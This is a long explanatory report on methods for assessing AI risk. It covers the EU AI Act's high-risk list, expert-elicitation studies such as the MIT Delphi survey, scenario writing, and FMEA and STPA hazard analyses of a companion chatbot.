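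The biology assistant is outside the high-risk tier because its provider does not intend anyone to make a pathogen with it, and the Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose. Annex III also has no entry for biological weapons. A general-purpose assistant could still become high-risk if its provider promoted it for every kind of work, but the reason would be that an employer might use it to rank job applicants. Providers of the most capable models underlying such assistants have separate duties if those models pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

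CV screening also came first in the invented table of expected harms, but a higher estimate of the chatbot's danger could change that order. Under the Act, the chatbot would stay in the same tier despite the higher estimate until someone amended the law.

### How a use gets onto Annex III later

The Commission can add a use to Annex III through a delegated act, without a full new law, if the use belongs to one of the eight existing areas and its risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. Article 7 lists what the Commission should consider, largely repeating the ten criteria from 2021. It sets no weights or passing score, and the Commission says it has some discretion in applying the criteria. The Commission can also remove a use that no longer poses a high risk, if doing so would not reduce people's overall protection.

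The restriction to existing areas matters most for new kinds of product. No area covers friendship or emotional support, so the Commission could list companion chatbots only by fitting them into an area such as biometrics or essential services. The Commission must review the list of uses every year, but it does not have to review the areas until August 2028.

For the first review, finished in May 2026, the Commission consulted national governments, received 547 responses from the public and examined 3,791 reported incidents. Around a fifth of the respondents suggested additions. The Commission left Annex III unchanged but put several uses under observation, including companion and therapy chatbots, debt collection, and some kinds of insurance. It left the list unchanged mainly because the duties for high-risk systems had not yet taken effect and many governments thought it premature to amend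 a list that nobody had applied.

The review also shows that new uses need more evidence to be listed than the original ones did. In 2021, the Commission listed uses while acknowledging that good evidence of harm was scarce. In 2026, one government proposed adding AI that helps authorities decide who may hold a firearms licence or work with explosives, but the Commission replied that there was "scant evidence" to justify it. The Commission also kept personalised learning software for people who teach themselves off the list, partly because it had found no incidents involving the software.

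The difference is defensible in law, since a parliament can act on a plausible argument, while an executive body extending someone else's law should have to show more. But the higher standard makes it harder to prevent harm, because a dangerous new use may have to injure people before it qualifies. The Article 7 criteria include potential harm, so the Commission could act sooner, though in its first review it repeatedly chose to wait for evidence.

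### The delay to 2027 and 2028

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 has since postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Council gave its final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). When it proposed the change, the European Commission said that countries were late in appointing regulators and that the technical standards companies would need were not ready. The duty to tell people they are dealing with AI was not delayed and began in August 2026, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*.

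Even after the new dates, the Act will exempt systems that were on the market before a cut-off date, unless their design changes significantly. Providers and public authorities must still bring systems meant for public authorities into compliance by August 2030.

The delay leaves people without the Act's protection for longer, but it makes the list easier to test. Companies don't have to take the Act's precautions for Annex III systems until December 2027, so incidents before then will show fairly well what happens without those precautions. This evidence will be imperfect because some companies are preparing early and other laws already apply to hiring, credit and policing.

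### How much the list leaves unclear

A list in law is supposed to let a company look up its answer. appliedAI, a German initiative that helps companies adopt AI, tried this with 106 AI systems used in business. It reported the results in *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023):

| Result | Share of the 106 systems |
|---|---|
| High-risk | 18% |
| Low-risk | 42% |
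| Unclear | 40% |

The high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%, depending on how the unclear cases were classified. Even the lowest figure is above the Commission's estimate of 5% to 15%. That does not refute the estimate, because appliedAI selected its systems rather than sampling at random from all those in use, and it worked from the draft law, before lawmakers had settled the exemption. appliedAI has since published a database of 641 classified examples, but a collection of examples cannot show how common each tier is either.

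Specialists at appliedAI could not classify two in five of the systems, and many of the unclear cases concerned employment, critical infrastructure, law enforcement or product safety. The study is better evidence of how clear the rules are than of how consistently people apply them. Measuring consistency would require several teams to classify the same systems separately.

The draft guidelines answer some of the questions that troubled appliedAI. Although they run to nearly 150 pages for Annex III alone, some of their tests are still matters of degree. For example, hiring software is high-risk if it "appreciably influences" the decision, and reasonable lawyers could disagree about whether a particular tool does.

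### Fixed categories and legal certainty

Some critics think guidance can't fix the underlying problem. Claudio Novelli and colleagues argued in *Taking AI Risks Seriously* (2023) that broad categories of use lead to misjudged risks, because the size of a risk depends on who is exposed in a particular setting and how vulnerable they are. They proposed assessing concrete scenarios instead.

Simple arithmetic supports part of their argument. Suppose a small firm screens 200 applicants a year and a national employment agency screens two million, and each uses a CV-screening system that wrongly rejects 1% of the people it assesses. The firm's system wrongly rejects two people a year and the agency's 20,000, but both systems are high-risk and carry the same basic duties. The Commission considers scale when it decides whether to list a type of use, but scale does not affect how a provider classifies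 an individual system. Like Microsoft's triggers, the list does not rank uses within the top tier.

In 2021 the Commission had considered a more flexible approach, in which the law would set out general criteria and each provider would assess its own system. The Commission accepted that this might catch dangerous uses that its list missed, but rejected it because companies would have faced higher costs and would not have known whether the rules applied to them.

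Canada's interview pilot suggests another reason for caution, because providers benefit from a low rating. A fixed list gives them less room to argue for one, and it lets an outsider check the classification without knowing how the team answered dozens of questions.

The final law gives the critics only half of what they wanted, because it is better at correcting categories that are too wide than at covering uses missing from the list. Article 6(3) allows a provider to move its own system down a tier based on the system's details, and a regulator can overrule a bad exemption. But nobody can use such details to move an unlisted system up. A regulator cannot, for example, declare a text-based companion chatbot high-risk because its users are unusually vulnerable.

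appliedAI's result weakens the argument from certainty without defeating it. Leaving 40% of systems unclear is a poor outcome for a rule whose main advantage is predictability. But asking every provider to estimate likelihood and severity would probably leave even more open to dispute, given how widely trained assessors disagree. The stronger objection to the list concerns the uses it omits, because better guidance cannot help with those.

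### The US, Colorado and South Korea

Other governments have written similar lists but attach them to different rules. White House memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, governs US federal agencies' own use of AI but does not regulate private companies. It applies the "principal basis" test to decisions or actions that significantly affect rights or safety, and lists uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact. An agency can decide that a particular listed use does not meet the definition, which gives it more freedom than an EU provider has.

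Colorado's law, as passed in May 2024, covers private companies. It applies to AI that is a substantial factor in a "consequential decision" about education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. In 2025, legislators delayed the date it would take effect.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has a category of "high-impact" AI that includes uses in energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities, transport, hiring, loans, public services and assessing school pupils. Companies must check in advance whether their system qualifies, and can ask the government to confirm their conclusion.

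All three lists would give CV screening extra scrutiny, at least within their own scope. None names companion chatbots as a category. The Colorado and Korean lists don't cover the biology assistant, but the US list includes work with hazardous biological agents, so a federal laboratory might have to treat a similar tool as high-impact.

### Agreement or borrowing

Many governments list hiring as a high-risk use of AI. Their agreement is stronger evidence that hiring is high-risk if they reached it independently. Suppose, for illustration, that a regulator who studies a use lists it 80% of the time if it is truly high-risk and 40% of the time if it is not. One listing then doubles the odds that the use is high-risk, and four independent listings multiply the odds by 16. If three of the four regulators copied the first, the four listings together only double the odds.

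The record suggests a good deal of borrowing. Before the EU published its first list, Renda and colleagues reviewed Canada's directive, a five-level scale from Germany's Data Ethics Commission, and schemes from five other countries for the European Commission. The European Commission drew on the Parliament's list of high-risk uses and then observed that its own list "largely overlaps" with it. Colorado and South Korea passed their laws after years of public debate about the EU's draft.

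Legislators in different places could also have reached similar lists without copying each other, by starting from existing legal protections. US law had banned discrimination in hiring, housing and lending decades before anyone used AI in these areas, and European law also protected people in many of the same situations. Even if they did, their agreement would mostly reflect a shared view of which decisions matter in people's lives, and would provide little evidence of how often AI gets those decisions wrong.

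The differences between the lists may be a better test of foresight. Colorado included housing, while respondents to the EU's 2025 consultation complained that Annex III did not clearly cover software for screening tenants. The US memorandum names biological agents, and Annex III does not. If one of these uses leads to serious harm, the governments that listed it will have shown some independent judgement.

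## Asking experts: structured surveys and the Delphi method

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting experts' judgements of probability or severity. It usually starts by collecting each person's answer separately, because agreement means less if some experts copied the others. If the most senior person in a committee speaks first, for example, the others may simply agree. In many versions, the organisers then combine the answers by a fixed rule. Expert elicitation can quantify things that a legal list leaves out, such as how likely a harm is.

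### How an elicitation works

Organisers begin by choosing the experts, and the choice can determine the result. Engineers who build companion chatbots would probably give them a lower risk rating than child psychiatrists would. Organisers can set entry requirements and recruit from several professions, but people who already worry about a danger may still be more willing to answer a survey about it.

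The questions need to be specific. If organisers ask how dangerous companion chatbots are, one expert may picture a single death and another widespread loneliness. It is better to ask about a particular harm, place and period, such as "For every million under-18s who use a companion chatbot in the UK in 2027, how many will need hospital treatment for self-harm that the chatbot encouraged?"

Experts then describe their uncertainty instead of giving a single number. In one common format, they give three figures. They think the true number has a 5% chance of being below the low figure, a 50% chance of being below the middle one, and a 5% chance of being above the high one. An expert who answers 5, 30 and 120 is 90% sure that the true number is between 5 and 120. In another format, experts spread 100 points across categories such as "minor" and "severe".

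In a Delphi study, experts answer questions, see the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. After two or three rounds, the organisers usually report an average or median that counts every expert equally. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and repeated rounds can clear up misread questions. But some experts may move towards the group's answer without being persuaded by its reasons.

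### Weighting experts by accuracy

Roger Cooke's Classical Model gives more weight to experts who have shown they can judge their own uncertainty. Before or alongside the real questions, each expert answers practice questions from the same field, to which only the organisers know the answers. For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), for example, the facilitator wrote practice questions about past changes in food prices.

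Each expert's three figures divide the possible answers into four ranges. Over many questions, the truth should fall below the low figure 5% of the time, between the low and middle figures 45% of the time, between the middle and high figures 45% of the time, and above the high figure 5% of the time. The calibration score compares these expected shares (p) with the shares observed on N practice questions (s):

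calibration = the probability that a chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly as this expert by chance. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, so experts can't earn a high weight by always giving very wide ones. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and the organisers use the weights to average the experts' probability distributions.

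Suppose three experts answer the question about hospital treatment, after ten practice questions each. All the answers and information scores are invented.

| Expert | Low, middle and high answers | Practice answers inside the expert's 90% range | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3, 4, 6 | 4 of 10 | 0.0018 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Ben | 4, 6, 9 | 4 of 10 | 0.0018 | 2 | 0.4% |
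| Carla | 5, 30, 120 | 8 of 10 | 0.83 | 1 | 99% |

Alice and Ben are overconfident. For each of them, three true values fell below the low figure, three fell above the high figure, and two fell in each middle range. Carla had one true value below her low figure, one above her high figure, and four in each middle range, which is close to what a well-calibrated expert should get.

In a Delphi study, the three see one another's answers. Alice raises her middle figure from 4 to 5, Ben stays at 6, and Carla lowers hers from 30 to 20. The median is 6 hospital cases per million users. Cooke's method relies almost entirely on Carla's original answer and gives about 30, five times as many.

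Cooke's answer is better only if Carla's skill on the practice questions carries over to the real one. Some evidence supports his method. *Expert Elicitation* covers 33 applications of it between 2006 and March 2015, and reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. Weighting them by performance gave more accurate and informative results than weighting them equally. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* found that performance weights did better than equal weights in all but one of the 33 studies.

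That record is weaker than it sounds, because the comparison tested the weights on the same practice questions used to set them. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticises earlier comparisons for this and for judging the winner by Cooke's own scoring formula. The best test would use the true answers to the real questions, but these rarely become available, so researchers set the weights on some practice questions and test them on the rest.

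The choice of practice questions can also distort the weights. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) points out that a perfectly calibrated expert could get a very low score for missing one unusual event if it affected many of the answers. Extra questions give a better estimate of each expert's skill but take more of their time, according to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020).

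Practice questions are hard to write for AI catastrophes. A facilitator could ask about past losses from cybercrime, but an expert who estimates those well may have no special skill at estimating the chance of an engineered pandemic.

### The survey of 272 experts

Alexander Saeri and colleagues at MIT and the University of Queensland ran a three-round Delphi study from September to November 2025 and published it in June 2026 as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. It is especially useful here because its experts put probabilities on many AI risks using the same scale and deadline.

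The 272 participants came from 37 countries. Each needed at least two years' relevant experience or three substantial contributions to research or policy. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Others joined through a public form or professional networks. Of the participants who gave the information, 79% were from Europe or North America and 45% worked at universities. Only nine worked for a frontier AI company. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but the researchers say the bank did not influence the results.

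They asked about the 24 types of risk in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database whose authors had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into seven groups:

| Group | Types of risk |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security vulnerabilities in AI systems |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of a shared sense of reality |
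| Malicious use | Disinformation and surveillance; weapons and cyberattacks; fraud and scams |
| Human–computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
| Society and environment | Power centralisation; inequality and unemployment; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety | AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare; multi-agent risks |

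For each risk in their field, experts spread 100 points across five levels of severity to show how likely each level was by 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", companies and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The researchers kept the second description short to avoid steering the experts, and they acknowledge that different experts may have pictured different policies.

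The full severity scale has ten kinds of harm. Three of them give an idea of how it works:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | No more than minor injuries | Under $10,000 | No more than minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
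| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | At least $100 billion | Global democratic collapse |

In October and November, participants saw charts of the group's answers, other experts' comments and AI-written summaries of those comments. They could then change their ratings. The survey form was pre-filled with their earlier answers, which saved time but also made it easy to leave those answers unchanged. In all, 214 people (79%) finished the three rounds.

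### What the experts ranked highest

The researchers turned each spread of points into an average from 1 to 5. These five risks had the highest averages under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
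| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | Between 5% and 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI that could cause mass harm through skills such as deception or weapons design, whether or not anyone deliberately misuses it. "Competitive dynamics" refers to a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems.

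**The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years under business as usual.** With pragmatic mitigations, they still gave all 24 at least a 5% chance, and put five above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation.

MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) notes that these percentages cannot be combined into an overall chance of catastrophe. The categories overlap, so one bioweapon attack could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If the eighteen risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). If they all described the same few disasters, it could be little more than 21.5%, the highest single figure.

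The order also depends on the measure. Competitive dynamics ties for first on mean severity but ranks fourth of these five on the chance of catastrophe. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Priority Risk View*, which lets readers explore the results, sorts by the chance of catastrophe by default.

Experts also rated AI users and the wider public as the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility for acting to governments, regulators and developers of general-purpose models. Among 14 industry sectors, they rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable.

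### Different experts for different risks

People rated the severity only of risks in their own field, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. This helps because a specialist in hiring bias may know little about bioweapons. But it also means that a ranking of the risks compares ratings from different groups of people.

This matters because only 0.05 points separate the top five risks on a five-point scale. If specialists in false information scored the same level of risk 0.1 points lower than specialists in dangerous capabilities did, correcting for the difference would move false information from fifth to first. The researchers warn that people may worry most about the subjects they work on. Asking every expert to rate the same few risks would have given some idea of how strictly each group scored.

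### Uneven severity levels

The scale puts very different harms in the same category. More than a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion and permanent authoritarian rule all count as catastrophic, though the researchers concede that the last might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. They raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test because some risks already cost more than that each year, but the change left no level for a loss of $50 billion, for example.

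Experts' comments suggest that they read the threshold differently. In comments on discrimination, false information, cyberattacks and fraud, some experts put it at about $20 billion a year, apparently by spreading $100 billion over five years. Some added that cyberattacks and AI scams had already passed it. On that reading, a catastrophe from cyberattacks was nearly certain, so most of the experts whose estimates averaged 21% must have read the threshold another way. Another expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the loss would count as catastrophic even if AI left society better off overall.

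The scale also lacks a baseline to compare AI with. One expert asked whether a flawed medical formula should count as harmful if the realistic alternative was an expensive test that many patients would never get. In a comment on the summary by Slattery (2026), *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, Vasco Grilo suggested that the probabilities might hardly change if the question covered all causes instead of only AI. In that case, they would be a poor measure of how much danger AI adds.

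Mean severity has the same weakness as the risk matrix, because it treats the steps between levels as equal. A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm scores 3, as does one with a 50% chance of negligible harm and a 50% chance of catastrophe. The first would kill at most 99 people, while the second would kill at least 500,000 on average if the catastrophe took the form of mass deaths. The chance of catastrophe is more useful for finding extreme risks, but it doesn't measure harm below the top level.

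### Nobody's accuracy was known

The study did not use practice questions, so it could not give more weight to people with good judgement. The intervals in the results show only how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far it might be from the truth.

The researchers acknowledge that their participants are specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions. They cite research in which specialists often gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled generalist forecasters did. They also say their results agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, but that is a loose standard, under which estimates of 2% and 20% would count as agreeing.

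This is a more serious problem for the percentages than for the ranking. If every expert exaggerated by the same factor, the ranking would stay the same. But it could still be wrong, because people who study bioweapons and people who study biased hiring may exaggerate by different amounts, and they have had very different chances to learn from past mistakes. The study supports the claim that many specialists see a substantial danger of catastrophe, but it gives much weaker grounds for telling a government that the danger is 21% rather than, say, 4%.

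### Why overreliance came both 8th and 20th

The researchers also asked all the experts, whatever their field, to choose the three risks that worried them most for the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation, with 23.5%. Overreliance and unsafe use came 8th, although it ranked 20th by mean severity.

Overreliance includes emotional dependence on AI, misplaced trust and weaker social ties. None of the scale's ten kinds of harm directly covers these. The scale has columns for harms such as property and environmental damage, but none for mental health, loneliness or lost skills. A teenager who gives up their friends for a chatbot would barely count on the scale unless the result was an injury, a death or a violation of their rights. The scale also has no level for the slow loss of human judgement, very hard to reverse, that one expert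 described after choosing overreliance as a top concern.

The two questions also went to different people. All 272 experts could name overreliance as a concern, but only the 111 who claimed expertise in it could rate its severity. Perhaps these specialists knew the danger was smaller than others feared. The researchers could check by comparing how often the specialists and the other experts named overreliance as a top concern. If the specialists named it just as often, the severity scale would be the more likely explanation.

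Dividing the risks into 24 types may have lowered the rank further. Experts discussed deaths linked to chatbots under toxic content, loss of human agency and competitive dynamics, so no single type covered the whole danger. A survey that listed "harm to users of companion chatbots" as one risk, with a column for psychological harm, might have produced a very different result.

To avoid this problem, a team should list the harms it cares about before choosing a scale, then check that the scale can record each one. Asking experts to rate their overall concern as well takes little extra effort, and a large gap between that rating and their answers on the scale can reveal a harm the scale has missed.

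### Applying the results to the three uses

The study ranks types of risk and rates how vulnerable sectors are, but it doesn't rank uses. The risk type "weapons and cyberattacks" includes military drones and a lone criminal with a coding assistant, and the sector "health care" includes software for diagnosing cancer and for booking appointments. Experts can rank narrower lists, as participants in a 2020 exercise did with AI-enabled crimes, but a company with three products still has to work out which risks apply to each product.

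| Use | Closest risk types | What the team still needs to find out |
|---|---|---|
| CV screening | Unfair discrimination; unequal performance; lack of transparency | Error rates for different groups, the number of applicants, and whether anyone checks rejections |
| Companion chatbot | Overreliance; toxic content; loss of privacy | The number of under-18 users, how often they mention self-harm, and how often the chatbot responds badly |
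| Biology research assistant | Weapons and cyberattacks; dangerous capabilities | Who has access, how much it helps beyond existing sources, and what else an attacker would need |

The study's 21% for weapons and cyberattacks is the chance of a catastrophe from any such use of AI, anywhere in the world, over five years. The biology assistant would account for only part of that chance, so copying the study's order, which would put the assistant near the top and the chatbot near the bottom, could misrank them. If a tenth of the chance comes from biological weapons, and a hundredth of that tenth from this particular assistant, the assistant's share is 0.021%, or about 1 in 4,800 over five years. Both fractions are invented, and a tenfold error in either would change the result as much as a tenfold error in the experts' estimate.

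For the chatbot, the team could get much better numbers by running its own small elicitation. It could ask practice questions with answers in company records, such as how many of last quarter's conversations reviewers flagged for self-harm, and give more weight to estimates from people who answered well. The same approach would help with CV screening, where an employer can get the answers by having recruiters recheck a sample of rejected applications.

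The biology team has no record of past attacks to draw on, but it could still work out how an attack might unfold and then ask experts about individual steps, for example whether a person without laboratory training could follow the assistant's instructions. It could test some of their answers with harmless experiments.

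## Scenario writing, hazard analysis and tools that suggest harms

Experts in a survey can only rate the harms the organisers thought to ask about. A team can look for other harms before launch by writing stories about how a use might turn out, tracing how the system might reach a dangerous state, or using software that suggests harms.

A team needs to think of many possible harms, include the ones that will occur, and work out which deserve attention first. Most studies of these methods measure how many harms people list, which is weak evidence of whether the list includes the harms that will occur or whether the team can prioritize them. A team that lists five harms from a companion chatbot, including self-harm, is better prepared than one that lists forty and omits it.

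### Writing scenarios

Planners have written scenarios since the 1950s, at first mainly for military and policy questions. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 59 computing studies that used scenarios, 21 of which were mainly about AI. Anticipating threats was only one of the studies' five purposes. Others included learning what users need and provoking ethical reflection, which a scenario can do even if it never comes true.

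*My Future with My Chatbot* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2024) analysed stories by 106 people in the US, each at least 1,000 characters long, about the future effects of personal chatbots. Forty stories described harm to individuals and 26 described harm to society. Some writers imagined users who became dependent on a chatbot and cut off from other people, while others expected chatbots to comfort people with depression. The reported themes do not include self-harm, which later became the best-known danger of these products.

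The study had no expert comparison group, so it can't show that lay people noticed something experts had missed. *Anticipating Impacts* (2023) provides somewhat better evidence. Its participants wrote stories about generative AI in news media, which included some effects that earlier work had not identified. Different groups also noticed different effects, apparently because they had different roles in producing or reading news.

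Lay people also miss some risks. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 people in the US about failures of an imaginary chatbot, such as recommending that a dog with diarrhoea be put down. Participants widely recognised failures visible in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often missed those that began with developers' earlier choices, such as how they collected data. A company could therefore ask users how a chatbot might affect their daily lives and ask specialists what in its design might cause problems.

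Scenarios can also describe the effect of a precaution. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024) used a language model to write stories about harm from generative AI and then rewrite them as if a new policy were in force. People rated both versions for qualities such as severity and plausibility. The two versions give predictions with and without the policy, which would help anyone testing them later, but the ratings only show what readers found believable.

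A believable scenario can still be unlikely. Suppose a teenager has a 10% chance of becoming dependent on a chatbot, and a dependent teenager has a 20% chance of leaving school. A scenario in which both happen has a 2% chance of coming true, but it may be more convincing than one in which the teenager only becomes dependent. Scenarios help a team find harms, but the team needs other evidence to rank them.

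### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list a system's components and ask how each could fail, why, and what would follow. For example, a companion chatbot's filter for detecting messages about self-harm might miss one because it contains new slang, and the chatbot would then continue the conversation as usual.

Many teams rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the ratings. If the missed message is rated 10, 3 and 7, the product is 210. This number can mislead for the same reason as a risk matrix score.

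FMEA works well for parts that break, but some harms occur when every part works. For example, a chatbot that is always available and remembers everything may work as its designers intended while a teenager who uses it stops seeing friends. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed at MIT, looks for unsafe interactions as well as broken parts. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) argues that studying interactions matters for AI because each system could operate exactly as trained and still create a hazard.

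### A companion chatbot in STPA

The following analysis is invented and much shorter than a real one would be.

**Step 1: Define the losses and hazards.** A loss is an outcome that the people concerned find unacceptable, according to *E-LENS* (2025). A hazard, much as in the OECD's definition, is a state that could lead to a loss. The team chooses two losses:

- A user dies or is injured through self-harm.
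- A user loses friendships, sleep or schooling.

It then identifies a hazard that could lead to each:

- A user is in crisis, and nobody who could help knows.
- The chatbot has replaced most of a user's contact with other people.

The team can turn each hazard into a safety rule by reversing it, as *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) explains. For example, the first hazard becomes "When a user is in crisis, someone who can help must know."

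**Step 2: Map who controls what.** The map includes people as well as software, and shows what information each controller receives.

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | The product team | Set targets; approve releases | Usage figures and complaints |
| Product team | The chatbot | Change the model; change the filters | Test results and sample conversations |
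| Chatbot | The conversation | Reply; connect the user to a trained person | The user's messages |
| Parent | The teenager's use | Set time limits | Whatever the teenager tells them |

**Step 3: Find the unsafe control actions.** The team asks how each control action could be unsafe. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) lists the usual possibilities, which are applied here to the example of connecting the user to a trained person.

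| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| The action is missing when needed | A user says goodbye to life during a role-play, and the chatbot stays in character |
| The action happens when it shouldn't | The chatbot treats ordinary sadness as a crisis, so the user learns to hide it |
| The timing is wrong | The chatbot offers help only after an hour of messages about a plan |
| The duration or content is wrong | The chatbot ends the call for help after one unanswered attempt |

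**Step 4: Explain how each unsafe action could happen.** The chatbot might stay in character because its filter reads one message at a time, while the warning signs have built up over weeks. It might also have incorrect information about the user, such as a false age entered by a 14-year-old, and so treat the goodbye as part of an adult's fiction.

Other causes are higher on the map, where managers see how long people use the chatbot but not why. A lonely teenager who talks to it until 3 a.m. looks to them like a satisfied customer, so they approve a new model that keeps people talking even longer. This can happen even if the filter, the model and the usage report all meet their specifications.

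The team can now write specific requirements, such as that the filter must account for earlier messages and that the managers' report must show late-night use by minors. The team can trace each requirement to a loss, so a later reader can see why it exists.

The losses a team lists limit what it can find. If the team listed only injury and death, it might never ask about late-night use. *A risk model and analysis method for the psychological safety* (2024) adapted STPA to psychological losses for people who encounter self-driving vehicles. A team assessing a companion chatbot would need to do something similar.

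STPA also takes a lot of work. Checking each of the seven control actions in the small map above for four kinds of problem gives 28 possibilities, each of which may have several causes. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes using language models for the repetitive parts. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that AI companies without a structured method assign one or two people to a trial, to learn how much work STPA takes and what it adds. It estimates that someone who already works in system safety could learn the method within a few weeks.

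STPA does not estimate probabilities, so the team can't use it to judge whether a missed crisis is more likely than a slow loss of friendships. The team could instead ask experts how likely each causal scenario is.

### Software that suggests harms

Several research groups have built software to help identify possible harms. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool that compares a new product with past incidents, and describes AHA!, ExploreGen and BLIP as earlier approaches. *Farsight* (2024) combines past incidents with suggestions from a language model. *ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025) uses people's answers about short scenarios to link types of bias to harms.

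| Tool | Source of its suggestions | What it gives the user |
|---|---|---|
| AHA! | A language model | Examples of harm to particular groups of people |
| ExploreGen | A language model | Possible uses of a technology, with EU AI Act risk levels |
| BLIP | Online articles | Summaries of undesirable consequences, sorted by category |
| Farsight | Incident reports and a language model | Possible uses, the people affected and harms to them |
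| ECHO | Answers from 251 students and GPT-4 | Tables linking types of bias to harms |
| RiskLens | 2,034 incidents and a language model | Similar incidents, scenarios, risk ratings and possible safeguards |

### Whether people list more harms

The evaluation of Farsight involved 42 people at Google with experience writing instructions for language models. Without help, each first spent up to ten minutes listing possible harms from an email summariser. They then assessed another product using Farsight, a simpler version of it, or a written guide. Finally, they listed harms from an article summariser, again without help.

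| Aid used in the middle task | People | Average change in harms listed without help |
|---|---|---|
| Farsight | 14 | +2.42 |
| Simpler version | 14 | +3.00 |
| Written guide | 14 | −0.14 |

People also changed how they looked for harms. At first, most started with ways the software could fail, much as in FMEA. Afterwards, more started with who might use it and for what. For example, Farsight suggested that an HR department might use a filter for toxic comments to screen job applicants, which surprised many participants. The study supports only a short-term learning effect, because each person took part in just one session.

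Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) studied teams in a newer paper, *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*. They ran ten workshops with 54 people. Six teams discussed a companion chatbot and four discussed a system for allocating donated kidneys. Half the teams could ask an AI tool for hints, related incidents or help with grouping ideas.

The chatbot teams with AI listed 48% more "impacts", but that total includes benefits and possible safeguards. The number of risks rose much less:

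| Use and type of idea | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot: benefits | 68 | 29 | +134% |
| Chatbot: risks | 96 | 80 | +20% |
| Chatbot: safeguards | 78 | 54 | +44% |
| Kidney system: benefits | 33 | 27 | +22% |
| Kidney system: risks | 46 | 42 | +10% |
| Kidney system: safeguards | 59 | 29 | +103% |

The paper's text reports 22% more impacts for the kidney system, but that figure matches only the benefits. Across all three types of impact, the difference is 41%. Each side had only three chatbot teams and two kidney teams, so one unusually talkative team could account for much of the difference in risks.

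### Whether they find the right harms

Govers and colleagues also had people who worked in law or AI engineering rate the ideas on five-point scales. Chatbot risks from teams with AI scored higher for plausibility (3.86 against 3.56) and severity (3.56 against 3.30), but were no more novel or specific to the chatbot. For the kidney system, risks from teams with AI were more specific to the use, but not significantly more plausible or severe.

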